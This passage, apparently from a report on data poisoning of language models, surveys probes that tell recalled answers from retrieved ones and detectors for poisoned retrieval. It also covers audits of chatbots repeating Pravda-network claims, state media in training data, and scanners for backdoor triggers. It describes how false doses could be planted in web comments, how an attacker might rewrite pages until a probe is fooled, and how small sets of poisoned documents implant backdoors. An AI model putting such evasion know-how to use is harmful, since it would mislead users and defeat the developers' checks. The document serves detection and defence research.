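An attention head's role can also change with the kind of text in the context. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) contradicted what Gemma-2b had learned about capital cities, using either one false sentence or a longer, coherent passage. Two of the four context heads that were most influential with the single sentence had the opposite effect with the longer passage. A probe trained on short contradictions might therefore give wrong results on a persuasive web page.

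### Locating the copied word

Kahardipraja and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the heads that copy text. It separated copied answers from recalled ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98 across three models. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attention weights also showed which word in the document the model had copied in 84% to 97% of cases.

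In one example, the question was where "llama" originates. The probe classified "South America" and "Africa" as recalled, and "Meta", the company behind the Llama models, as read from the document. A probe like this could in principle show that a chatbot copied a dose from a page but recalled a side effect in the same reply.

But the team trained the probe on documents that contradicted the model's memory. Every copied answer in those examples had overridden a memorised one, so the probe may have learned to recognise how the model resolves a conflict. That wouldn't help with a planted dose that is in both the weights and the retrieved page, because the two sources agree.

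### Making a model use only one source

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, wanted training examples without such conflicts, so their software, AttriWiki, builds examples in which the model should have only one possible source for the answer.

They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and picked up to three names from each passage. They then used three kinds of prompt to test whether a model could supply each name from memory. If any prompt worked, they counted the name as known, and GPT-4o-mini removed every mention of it from the passage. The model could then complete a sentence such as "The king is called ..." only from memory. If no prompt worked, the name stayed in the passage, and the model had to read it there. GPT-4o-mini removed a different name from these passages, so that a missing name wouldn't reveal whether the answer came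 from memory or the passage.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each example, the team recorded the activations in every layer and trained a probe to predict whether the answer came from memory. The probe first blends the layers,

h̄ = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L,

where h₁ to h_L are the activations in each of the L layers, and the weights α₁ to α_L are positive and add up to 1. It then computes

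p = σ(w · h̄ + b).

Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. If w · h̄ + b is 2, for example, the probability that the answer came from memory is 0.88. Training sets the layer weights as well as w and b, so the researcher doesn't have to guess which layers matter. Most of the layer weight falls on layers in the middle or somewhat later.

The table gives macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes missed cases and false alarms and weights the two labels equally. Each range covers the three models.

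| Classifier | At the first word of the answer | At the end of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Weighted layers, linear probe | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Weighted layers, small neural network | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

Two classifiers given only the text of the passages scored about 0.66, which is better than guessing because passages about well-known names use different vocabulary from passages about obscure ones. The gap between 0.66 and 0.96 suggests that the activations contain much more information about the source than the wording does.

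### Does the probe detect the source or just the presence of the answer?

Brink and colleagues tested the linear probe on two other sets of questions without retraining it. It was right 92% to 99.6% of the time on SQuAD, where the models had to read the answer in a passage, and 96% to 99.6% of the time on WebQuestions, where they had no passage. A probe that only detected whether a passage was present would also do well on both tests. To rule this out, the team paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the probe still classed 92% of those answers as recalled.

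A harder test used unrelated passages that happened to contain the right answer. The linear probe's accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B fell to 72%, and the small neural network's fell to 54%, close to guessing. Both seem to rely partly on whether the answer's words appear in the context. If a chatbot recalled "200 mg" as the dose of Zelvorin while reading a page that gave 200 mg for another medicine, the probe could wrongly attribute the answer to the page.

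The team also tested questions that the model could answer from either memory or the passage. The probe attributed 87.1% of these answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues take this as evidence that models tend to use the passage when both sources are available. That fits other research on how readily models follow documents, but this test has no independent record of which source the model used. Even if the probe's attribution is right, a developer can't tell from it how to fix an answer that either source could have produced alone.

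The model made more mistakes when it used the wrong source. When it needed its memory but the probe indicated that it had relied on an irrelevant passage, errors were up to about 70% more frequent. When it needed the passage but relied on memory, they were about 30% more frequent. Many answers were wrong even when the model used the right source, so the probe can't replace fact-checking.

The probe also worked less well on subjects that AttriWiki hardly covered. On prompts that contradicted the models' memory, it scored 0.77 to 0.81 overall, better than an earlier probe trained on such contradictions. But on questions about companies and their products, it scored only 0.37 for Mistral and 0.54 for Llama. AttriWiki also excludes numbers and quantities, so a developer would need to test the probe on doses before relying on it to explain the "200 mg" in the medicine example.

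### Running the model with and without the document

Yu and colleagues studied a case in which the retrieved document may itself have been in the training data. Their method runs the model once with the document and once without it, and records the activations at the last token of the prompt. For each layer ℓ, it computes

sℓ = (hℓᶜ − hℓ⁰) · vℓ,

where hℓᶜ is the list of activations with the document, hℓ⁰ is the list without it, and vℓ is a fixed direction. The team chose the direction along which these differences varied most across 100 passages. If the difference in a layer were (3, 1) and the direction were (0.8, 0.6), the score would be 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the method still reduces each layer to one score.

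A simple classifier then uses the scores from 10 to 23 layers, along with a few measures of how much the model's output changed, to predict whether the document was in the training data. Leaving out the output measures made little difference, so the activations supplied nearly all the signal.

The main test used 250 passages from Wikipedia and nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The classifier's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model. Methods based only on the probability the model assigned to the passage scored between 0.55 and 0.60.

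Yu and colleagues say that their method doesn't identify the source of an individual answer. A model can read a document that was also in its training data. In a poisoning case, a model might learn "200 mg" from comments on many websites and later retrieve a new page with the same dose. A correct result would show that the page was not in the training data, but an investigator could easily misread that as evidence that the weights were clean.

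### Whether date or topic could explain the result

The main dataset doesn't record which passages the models were trained on. It labels text from before 20 March 2017 as training data and text from after 1 February 2018 as new. But all nine models came out years after February 2018, and many developers train on Wikipedia, as Brink and colleagues note. The models may therefore have trained on both groups, in which case the classifier would be separating older passages from newer ones.

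Topic is a less likely explanation. Yu and colleagues repeated the test on three models after matching each older passage with the most similar newer one. The AUC changed by no more than 0.06 and stayed between 0.73 and 0.92. But the matched passages still came from different periods, so this control doesn't rule out an effect of date. The team also shuffled the labels, and the AUC fell to 0.5, but that doesn't rule out a date effect either, because shuffling would remove a date signal too.

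Other results suggest that some of the signal comes from the passages themselves. A classifier given only a model's final-layer activations for each passage, with no comparison between runs, had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.83 and did better than the full method on both Llama models. A classifier trained only on the passages' words, like the one Brink and colleagues used, might have shown how much of the signal came from the wording, but the baselines don't include one.

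The method also did well on BookMIA, a collection of book excerpts, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97. The two groups in BookMIA contain different books, so their subjects and dates could differ as well. On MIMIR, a third dataset, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this failure to MIMIR's two groups coming from different collections of text. This is puzzling, because groups that differ in more ways are usually easier for a classifier to separate. Other possible explanations are that the labels are wrong for these models, or that the signal in the main dataset comes largely from a date difference that MIMIR lacks.

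The exact scores may also be unreliable. Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.778 in the main comparison but 0.957 in later tests on the same dataset. The team's test set also included the 100 passages they had used to choose the directions, which could have raised the scores slightly. A better test would compare two copies of one model, only one of which had trained on a given set of passages. The passages and their dates would be the same for both copies, so any difference would come from training.

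### Detecting poisoned retrieval from activations

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, used activations more narrowly, to detect when a retrieval attack has produced an answer. They collected 3,000 questions from each of three datasets and planted false texts for half of them, mainly with the PoisonedRAG method. They then recorded every layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered.

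Their detector is a neural network that converts each set of activations into a shorter list of numbers. In training, it receives three examples at a time: an anchor a, another example s of the same kind, and an example o of the other kind. It minimises

max(distance(a, s) − distance(a, o) + margin, 0),

which pulls examples of the same kind together and pushes the two kinds apart. To classify a new answer, the detector finds the closest of about 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

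Across five models and three datasets, the detector caught 97.0% to 99.9% of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of the correct ones. It did almost as well when only one of the five retrieved texts could be false. Checking an answer took about two milliseconds.

These figures don't show that the detector can tell a poisoned page from poisoned weights. Every poisoned example was a wrong answer based on false text, and every clean example was a correct answer based on accurate text, so the detector could have learned to recognise wrong answers in general, or the style of the planted passages. If a model with "200 mg" in its weights gave that dose after reading harmless pages, the detector might wrongly flag the pages or flag nothing.

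Comparison with other methods raises the same doubt. On Llama 3 8B, a classifier that used only the retrieved texts caught 95% to 98% of the poisoned cases, with false alarms on 2% to 7% of the clean ones. Tan and colleagues' detector caught 97% to 99%, with 1% to 2% false alarms, so most of what it needed was apparently visible in the text. To isolate the effect of whether an answer came from memory or from retrieved text, the test would also have had to include wrong answers from memory and correct answers given despite a planted text.

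### Poisoned weights and informed attackers

None of these teams reports testing its probe or detector on a model whose weights someone had deliberately poisoned. The recalled answers in AttriWiki were ordinary facts from Wikipedia, which probably appeared many times in the models' training data. A false dose learned from a few thousand comments might produce weaker signals or use different heads. As with the search-off test, a correct "recalled" label wouldn't show that anyone had planted the dose.

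In the closest test of overdetermined answers, memory and the passage were each sufficient, but there was no known right label, and a single right label may not exist. Zhao and colleagues found that when several sources agree, their information gradually accumulates across the layers, and the total determines how strongly it influences the output. A probe that must choose between "memory" and "context" would hide this accumulation. Backdoors pose a similar problem, because a probe might correctly class the false dose as recalled but miss the page that supplied the trigger.

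A proper test would involve training copies of real models with and without the poisoned data, then giving each copy both clean and poisoned documents. Trinh and colleagues tested context attribution on similar pairs of models, but these teams have not tested their probes this way.

The teams also don't report tests against an attacker who knows about the probe. An attacker who plants web pages could download an open model, train a probe on it and keep rewriting a page until the probe classed the copied dose as recalled. It isn't clear whether that page would also fool the probe on a different company's model. Someone who poisons pretraining data has less control, because they can't inspect the activations of a model that doesn't exist yet. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their code could help attackers adapt, and suggest adding more information to the detector.

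All of these methods need the model's activations, which are available to its developer and to anyone running a model with public weights, but not to people using a commercial chatbot. The methods take little money or computing time. Brink and colleagues added a third model to AttriWiki for $2.33 in fees and at most about ten hours on one GPU, and the finished probe uses activations that the model computes anyway. But each model needs its own probe, and a developer that retrains a model may have to build a new one.

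## Whether the Pravda network works through training data or through search

Outsiders without access to a chatbot's activations can only ask it questions and study the answers. Several teams have done this to find out how often chatbots repeat claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, and from similar sources. Their estimates range from 5% to about 70% of answers. Most of their tests don't show whether a claim came from the model's weights or from search.

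### The network and the claim about it

The network started in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, it had grown to about 150 sites covering 49 countries in dozens of languages, and had spread at least 207 false claims. The sites republish material from others, including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and do no original reporting.

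The American Sunlight Project (2025), a US non-profit, found that the Pravda network's sites were largely identical and automated. It concluded that the network "appears to be set up to flood large-language models" with pro-Kremlin content, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". It estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

Eight days later, in March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published Sadeghi and Blachez's (2025) audit of ten chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. The audit quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that one propagandist had the idea, but it is weak evidence of what the network's operators intend.

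Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the Pravda network was flooding both search results and web crawlers. Showing that it works through training data requires evidence that crawlers collected its pages, that a developer trained a model on them, and that this training changed the model's answers. Showing that it works through search requires only evidence that a chatbot found a page and used it.

### How the audits reached such different figures

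At least five other teams have since tested chatbots on Russian claims or sources. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reused some of NewsGuard's questions and added their own. *Talking points* (2025), by Maristany de las Casas for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), counts citations of Russian sources. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, also counts citations. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), by Greene and Shapiro, describes the largest audit. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose subjects with little mainstream coverage.

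| Audit | Answers | Questions | What the team counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 450 | 15 Pravda claims, each in an innocent, a leading and a malign version | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | 13 yes-or-no questions about Kremlin claims | Supporting the claim; citing a Pravda site | 5%; 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 | 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages | Citing any Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
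| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 | 6,000 questions generated from propaganda and news reports | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
| GDI | 256 | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | About 70% |

The choice of questions explains much of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 each question eight times. Three of the 13 questions were about well-known claims, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard, and the other five closely followed Pravda stories, such as one asking whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

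No chatbot cited Pravda when asked about the well-known claims. The chatbots cited it in 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and in 20 of 160 answers to the questions based on Pravda stories. All 20 came from Copilot, which cited Pravda in half of its 40 answers to those questions. Someone auditing Copilot alone could have reported a citation rate of 0% or 50%, depending on which questions they chose.

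The wording of a question also affects which sources a chatbot cites. Maristany de las Casas found Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to "malicious" ones. One malicious question was a request for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks in Europe. A chatbot that complies with such a request has to look for pages that support the claim. Two thirds of NewsGuard's questions were leading or malign.

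Teams also differ in what they count. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard counted some claims as repeated even when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. In their own audit, only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used the link to support a false claim. GDI's figure of about 70% includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia or warned about it. Mistral Large presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about 34% of all its answers. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 28% and about 20%.

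Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they used too few questions. Their own result is probably the best estimate of how often chatbots repeat Kremlin narratives across many questions about Ukraine. The rate was even lower for ordinary questions not drawn from propaganda themes. GDI's result is a better guide to what happens when a propagandist has little competition.

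FDD's results suggest that ordinary questions can lead chatbots to cite Pravda. Chatbots cited Pravda or TASS, Russia's state news agency, for 20% of FDD's neutral questions about Ukraine. When FDD asked for the latest casualty figures, Claude, which searches with Brave rather than Google, cited Pravda, although no Pravda site appeared in the first 100 Google results for the same question. But FDD ended every question with an instruction to cite sources, and its 20% figure combines Pravda and TASS.

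### Signs that the claims came through search

Many of the answers linked to Pravda pages. In NewsGuard's first audit, seven of the ten chatbots cited specific Pravda articles, according to UNITED24 Media. Alyukov and colleagues found no invented web addresses in the chatbot answers they examined, which suggests that the chatbots had retrieved the pages, though a link doesn't prove that the page caused the answer.

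The dates of some claims are better evidence. Alyukov and colleagues tested the chatbots on 22 April 2025, and their most specific questions were based on Pravda stories from that February and March. That left too little time for a company to collect a story, train a model on it and release the model. But older versions of the stories about biological laboratories could have been in training data.

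GDI used an even more recent claim, that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russia's defence ministry announced the capture in July 2026, but GDI says it never happened. In August, Mistral answered that Russia had taken the village. GDI asked the same question eight times, and Mistral sometimes found no evidence for the claim and sometimes presented it as settled fact, with other answers in between. The model's weights may have contributed to this variation, but they can't have been the source of a claim that was only weeks old.

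Changes in which sources a chatbot cites also suggest that the network works through search. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but later used the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site. If Microsoft had blocked the sites, the search tool could have found the same claims elsewhere.

NewsGuard's later tests covered false claims in the news more generally. Mezha reports that chatbots repeated such claims in 18% of answers in 2024 and 35% in August 2025, and that Sadeghi attributed the increase to chatbots' use of live search results. But Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that chatbots had also started declining fewer questions, so search may not explain the whole rise. In January 2026, the rate was just over 28% across 11 chatbots and ten claims, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

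The most useful check would be to ask the same questions with search on and off, but the teams don't mention doing this in their accounts of these audits. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, though they asked for web addresses in every question, which probably encouraged it to search.

GDI came closest to such a test by excluding 191 sites from Claude's search results. Those sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 answers without the exclusion list and for one with it. But Claude agreed with the false or contested claim about as often either way (10 and 13 times out of 34). The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. The result might mean that other sites had repeated the claims, or that Claude had learned some of them in training.

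### Whether data voids rule out the training route

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the Pravda citations better than grooming does. They argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited Pravda on many kinds of questions, instead of almost only on obscure claims that reliable outlets had not covered.

This evidence supports the view that chatbots cite Pravda when search finds little else. It is weaker evidence against training-time poisoning, because a model can repeat a claim it learned in training without citing a source. Training data also contains fewer competing accounts of obscure claims, so poisoned training data and poisoned search results could both produce the same pattern.

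Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, even though it never cited Pravda. Those answers could have come from pages it didn't cite, from its training data or from ordinary error. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out hallucination.

A data void and deliberate manipulation can both contribute to an AI's answer, since a propagandist can choose a subject because nobody else has covered it. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda does this, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes in bulk will fill some data voids without looking for them.

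### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab provides the best evidence that crawlers have collected Pravda's pages. Common Crawl's archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site makes crawling easy by publishing a sitemap, a list of its pages that crawlers can follow.

Pravda has also gained links from more trusted sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, nearly half of them in Russian. These links can lead crawlers and readers to Pravda, but they don't add the text of its articles to Wikipedia.

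Common Crawl's English Pravda pages are unlikely to have caused the results that NewsGuard published in March 2025, because the archive had almost none of those pages four months earlier. Developers could still have collected Pravda pages with their own crawlers, or from the network's sites in other languages.

Even 40,000 pages is only about 0.002% of the roughly 2 billion in a single monthly crawl. If each page repeated one of the 207 false claims NewsGuard counted, and the pages were spread evenly among the claims, each claim would have about 190 pages, far fewer than the 2,000 to 10,000 documents Slocum and colleagues usually needed to implant a belief. But some claims will have far more pages than others, and because Pravda copies its material, the same claims also appear on other sites.

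A crawled page doesn't necessarily become training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a developer that removed the Pravda network and websites sanctioned under EU law from its training text. DFRLab expects smaller developers of open models to be more exposed, because they depend more on public crawls and are less likely to filter them carefully.

### Asking a model to finish an article

DFRLab looked for propaganda in the weights of Llama 3.1 405B Base by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it reproduced the rest. A base model suits this test because post-training can hide what a model has memorised.

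A long exact match is strong evidence that the model trained on the text. Suppose a model that had never seen an article could guess each next word correctly half the time. Its chance of getting 100 words in a row would be 0.5¹⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10³⁰.

The model reproduced a January 2023 article almost word for word from RT, Russia's state broadcaster, that made a false claim about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also reproduced a press release from CGTN, China's English-language state television channel, about an Iraq War documentary.

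Meta's model did not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the long-running Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that an archived page may never reach a model's training data, since Meta first filters its data and removes duplicates. But models memorise only a small part of their training text, mostly passages that appear many times, so Meta could have trained on these pages without the model memorising any of them.

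The test can't settle whether Pravda has influenced a model's weights, because Llama 3.1 405B has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and most Pravda articles appeared later. Even the RT result shows only that the model memorised the article, not that a chatbot built from the model would repeat the false claim when someone asks about Ukraine's laboratories. The base model had the article's opening to continue, and an ordinary user's question wouldn't include that.

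### Chinese state media and the training route

The strongest evidence that propaganda can influence chatbots through training concerns openly state-controlled media. It comes from the six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026).

They first searched for state-coordinated text in CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl. For comparison they used 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes approved content. They measured the overlap between two documents as

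cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a and b list how often each sequence of five words occurs in each document. They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two documents with 500 different sequences each would reach that score by sharing 100 of them. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 85.6% and 94.8% of them involved copying.

The team matched 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

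Waight and colleagues ran their own completion test to find out whether commercial models had trained on such text. They gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. Depending on the model, 3% to almost 10% of the endings closely matched the originals. Unlike DFRLab, the team also tested a baseline of phrases common in other Chinese web text, and the models completed the state-coordinated phrases at least as often. Messing, a member of the team, repeated the test on newer models in 2026 and found much higher rates of memorisation.

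Only the third study directly tests cause and effect. The team took Llama 2 13B, a model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued pretraining separate copies on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects from the same period, or general web text. They then finetuned every version on the same English instructions. They asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

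After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave more favourable answers almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. When the team asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democracy.

In this experiment, changing the training text changed the answers, and the effect remained after finetuning. But in the experiments by Graf and colleagues, finetuning removed most of the effect of planted opinions. One likely reason for the difference is that the scripted news was concentrated near the end of Llama 2's training. Waight and colleagues note that later text probably has more influence, and that they don't know how closely their method resembles commercial training. They also used 6,400 articles, far more than the 250 documents that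 Souly and colleagues used to plant a gibberish backdoor.

The other three studies are correlational. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for other questions. The difference was similar for questions that real users had asked. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to be more favourable to governments with less press freedom when answering in the local language than in English.

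Differences between languages could have other causes. People writing in Chinese may be more favourable to China even without state influence, and developers may train their chatbots differently for different languages. The team found that the pattern across countries didn't extend to questions about the United States or China, and that it mostly held when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison. These checks make it less likely that the pattern comes from a general tendency to be positive in some languages, but they can't show what a commercial model would have answered without state media in its training data. Waight and colleagues say that no single study is decisive, and base their conclusion on all six.

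They expect this kind of influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a great deal of text, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that has little other training text and is spoken mainly in one country. Pravda publishes a great deal and copies much of its wording, but in English it competes with far more independent reporting. Unlike Chinese censors, it also can't remove opposing text. Its sites in less common languages may therefore pose a greater risk to training data than its English site.

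### What the evidence supports for each campaign

| Campaign | Crawled? | In a model's training data? | Changed answers through training? | Found through search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Yes, mostly since late 2024 | Possible, but not shown | Not shown | Yes, most often on obscure claims |
| RT | Yes | Almost certainly, for the article about laboratories | Not tested | Yes. ChatGPT cited an RT article that another site had reposted. |
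| Doppelgänger | Yes, nearly 10,000 pages | No sign of it in Llama 3.1 405B | Not tested | Not tested |
| Glassbridge | Press releases, but mostly empty pages otherwise | Some press releases | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chinese state media | Yes | Yes in an open dataset, and probably in commercial models | Yes in Llama 2, and probably in commercial models | Yes. Chatbots cited *China Daily* for 20% of FDD's questions about Taiwan. |

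Search is so far a better-supported explanation of the Pravda results than training data. That could change with models trained on Common Crawl's more recent archives, which contain far more Pravda pages. To test the training route, researchers would need to turn search off, ask these models about Pravda claims old enough to be in their training data, and compare the answers with those of models trained before the network existed.

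## Auditing and repairing the weights

The outside teams that audited chatbots for Pravda claims could only ask questions and read the answers. A developer can also filter text before the model trains on it, save copies of the model during training, and inspect or change the weights afterwards.

### Filtering text before training

The filters that Graf and colleagues tested score each page as a whole. One of their short planted comments makes up less than 4% of a 1,000-word page, so the page's score depends almost entirely on what its owner wrote. The filter that removes duplicates also missed the comments, because it compares whole documents and pages with different articles don't match even when they contain the same comment.

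Graf and colleagues suggest that text-extraction software could recognise comment sections and either drop them or filter them more strictly. They also suggest that developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different crawls, and treat the page as riskier if new user comments have appeared in between.

The team gives no figures for how well these measures would work, and none of them checks whether a dose is correct. Dropping comments would stop the Zelvorin attacker from using comment sections, but it would also discard forums where the replies are the useful part, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who owns a website. Filtering by origin works only for sources the developer can identify, and Waight and colleagues found that most state-coordinated Chinese text was outside known government and news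 sites. Comparing versions would flag many harmless comments, and it can't help when the crawler first visits a page after the attack.

### Saving copies during training

A developer that saves copies of a model during pretraining could ask each copy the same questions about sensitive subjects, such as maximum doses. If the answer for Zelvorin changed from 20 mg to 200 mg between two copies, the developer would know which stretch of training data to search first. This would work less well if the planted comments were spread evenly through the data, because the answer might change gradually.

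Saved copies are also useful later because some detection methods need a version of the model from before it saw the poison. If the poison was in the pretraining data, a copy from before the first planted comment might have learned too little to make a good comparison.

### Detecting edited facts

*Knowledge edits* are the easiest planted claims to detect in a finished model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes a classifier that separates facts edited into a model from facts learned in pretraining. Its inputs are the model's activations at the end of a prompt and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities, and it needs only 126 training examples.

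Its F1 score was between 74% and 98% for edits made with ROME and MEMIT, which tend to make the new answer unusually probable. For MEND and a similar method, MALMEN, the score was only 54% to 81%. The auditor also has to know which editing method the attacker used and supply a list of facts to check.

The classifier doesn't cover facts added by finetuning. It would also label a false dose from poisoned web pages "unedited", because the model learned it in pretraining. An "unedited" result for "200 mg" therefore doesn't rule out poisoned training data and, if anything, gives the developer a reason to search that data.

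*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced EditScope, a method that works without a list of suspected facts. It trains one layer of a model to recover the planted answer from an edited weight matrix. After training on 600 edited matrices, it recovered the planted answer for 88.5% to 99.7% of new edits, depending on the model and the version of ROME. This works because ROME concentrates its change in one matrix. Pretraining on poisoned comments instead adjusts weights throughout the model, as training on any other text does.

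### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after finetuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the finetuning, and computed

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after finetuning − hⱼ before finetuning),

where hⱼ is the list of activations in the middle layer at token j, for the first five tokens of each text. They translated this difference into related words, and also added it to the finetuned model's activations while it wrote. When they did this to a model trained on false facts about baking, and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about methods for baking cakes.

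An agent running on GPT-5 used these clues to work out what each of 33 models had trained on. Twenty of the models had false facts planted in them. The agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the models with five questions to each, while an agent without the clues identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions. But for a false-fact model, naming the topic, such as cake baking, counted as success. The agent's descriptions were detailed and accurate enough to score at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

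The method still worked when the earlier version was the base model, before any post-training, but it depends on the finetuning data being narrow. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents' average scores no longer exceeded the level for naming the topic. Slocum and colleagues used that same mixture to plant their false facts, and poisoned comments would make up a far smaller share of a pretraining dataset. The comparison is therefore best suited to a downloaded model that someone has finetuned on little except false text.

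### Scanning for backdoors

A backdoor scanner looks for the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced one for models with public weights that works even if the user doesn't know what the backdoor does. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner extracts text the model has memorised, picks out strings that stand out, and ranks them by how closely the model's outputs and attention match the patterns typical of a trigger.

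*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in most of the six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. The largest model had 14 billion weights, so the results may not extend to the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

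The scanner also assumes one fixed trigger phrase at the start of the prompt, as Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 models with more varied backdoors and set realistic limits on the defender, who has the weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for but has no training data or clean version of the model.

In their most successful method, they added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests. But the team had put the trigger among the candidates, so the result shows that a defender can recognise a trigger after trying it, not that they would think to try it. A defender can test every token individually but not every phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ phrases of five tokens.

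Many harmless strings also produced the behaviour. In one model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens were enough to get a harmful prompt labelled safe. To separate real triggers from these, Hughes and colleagues measured

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

where B is how strongly the model's activations point towards refusing (or another behaviour of interest), θ is the weights and x is the input. M describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of the weights on B. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strongest such effect. A trigger tends to bypass the usual refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls. The team divided σ₁ with the candidate string by σ₁ without it. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.8 or less removed most of the false leads and almost none of the real triggers.

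Other methods give less exact clues. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method found related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none set off the backdoor. Linear probes can detect when a backdoor is about to act, with an AUC above 0.99 in controlled tests, but only once the trigger is in the prompt.

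### Why a false belief is harder to find

A backdoored model behaves differently with and without the trigger, and a scanner can look for that difference. A model that has learned the wrong dose of Zelvorin answers 200 mg to everyone who asks, so there is no trigger to find and no normal behaviour to compare with. To catch the error, an auditor has to ask about Zelvorin and already know the right dose.

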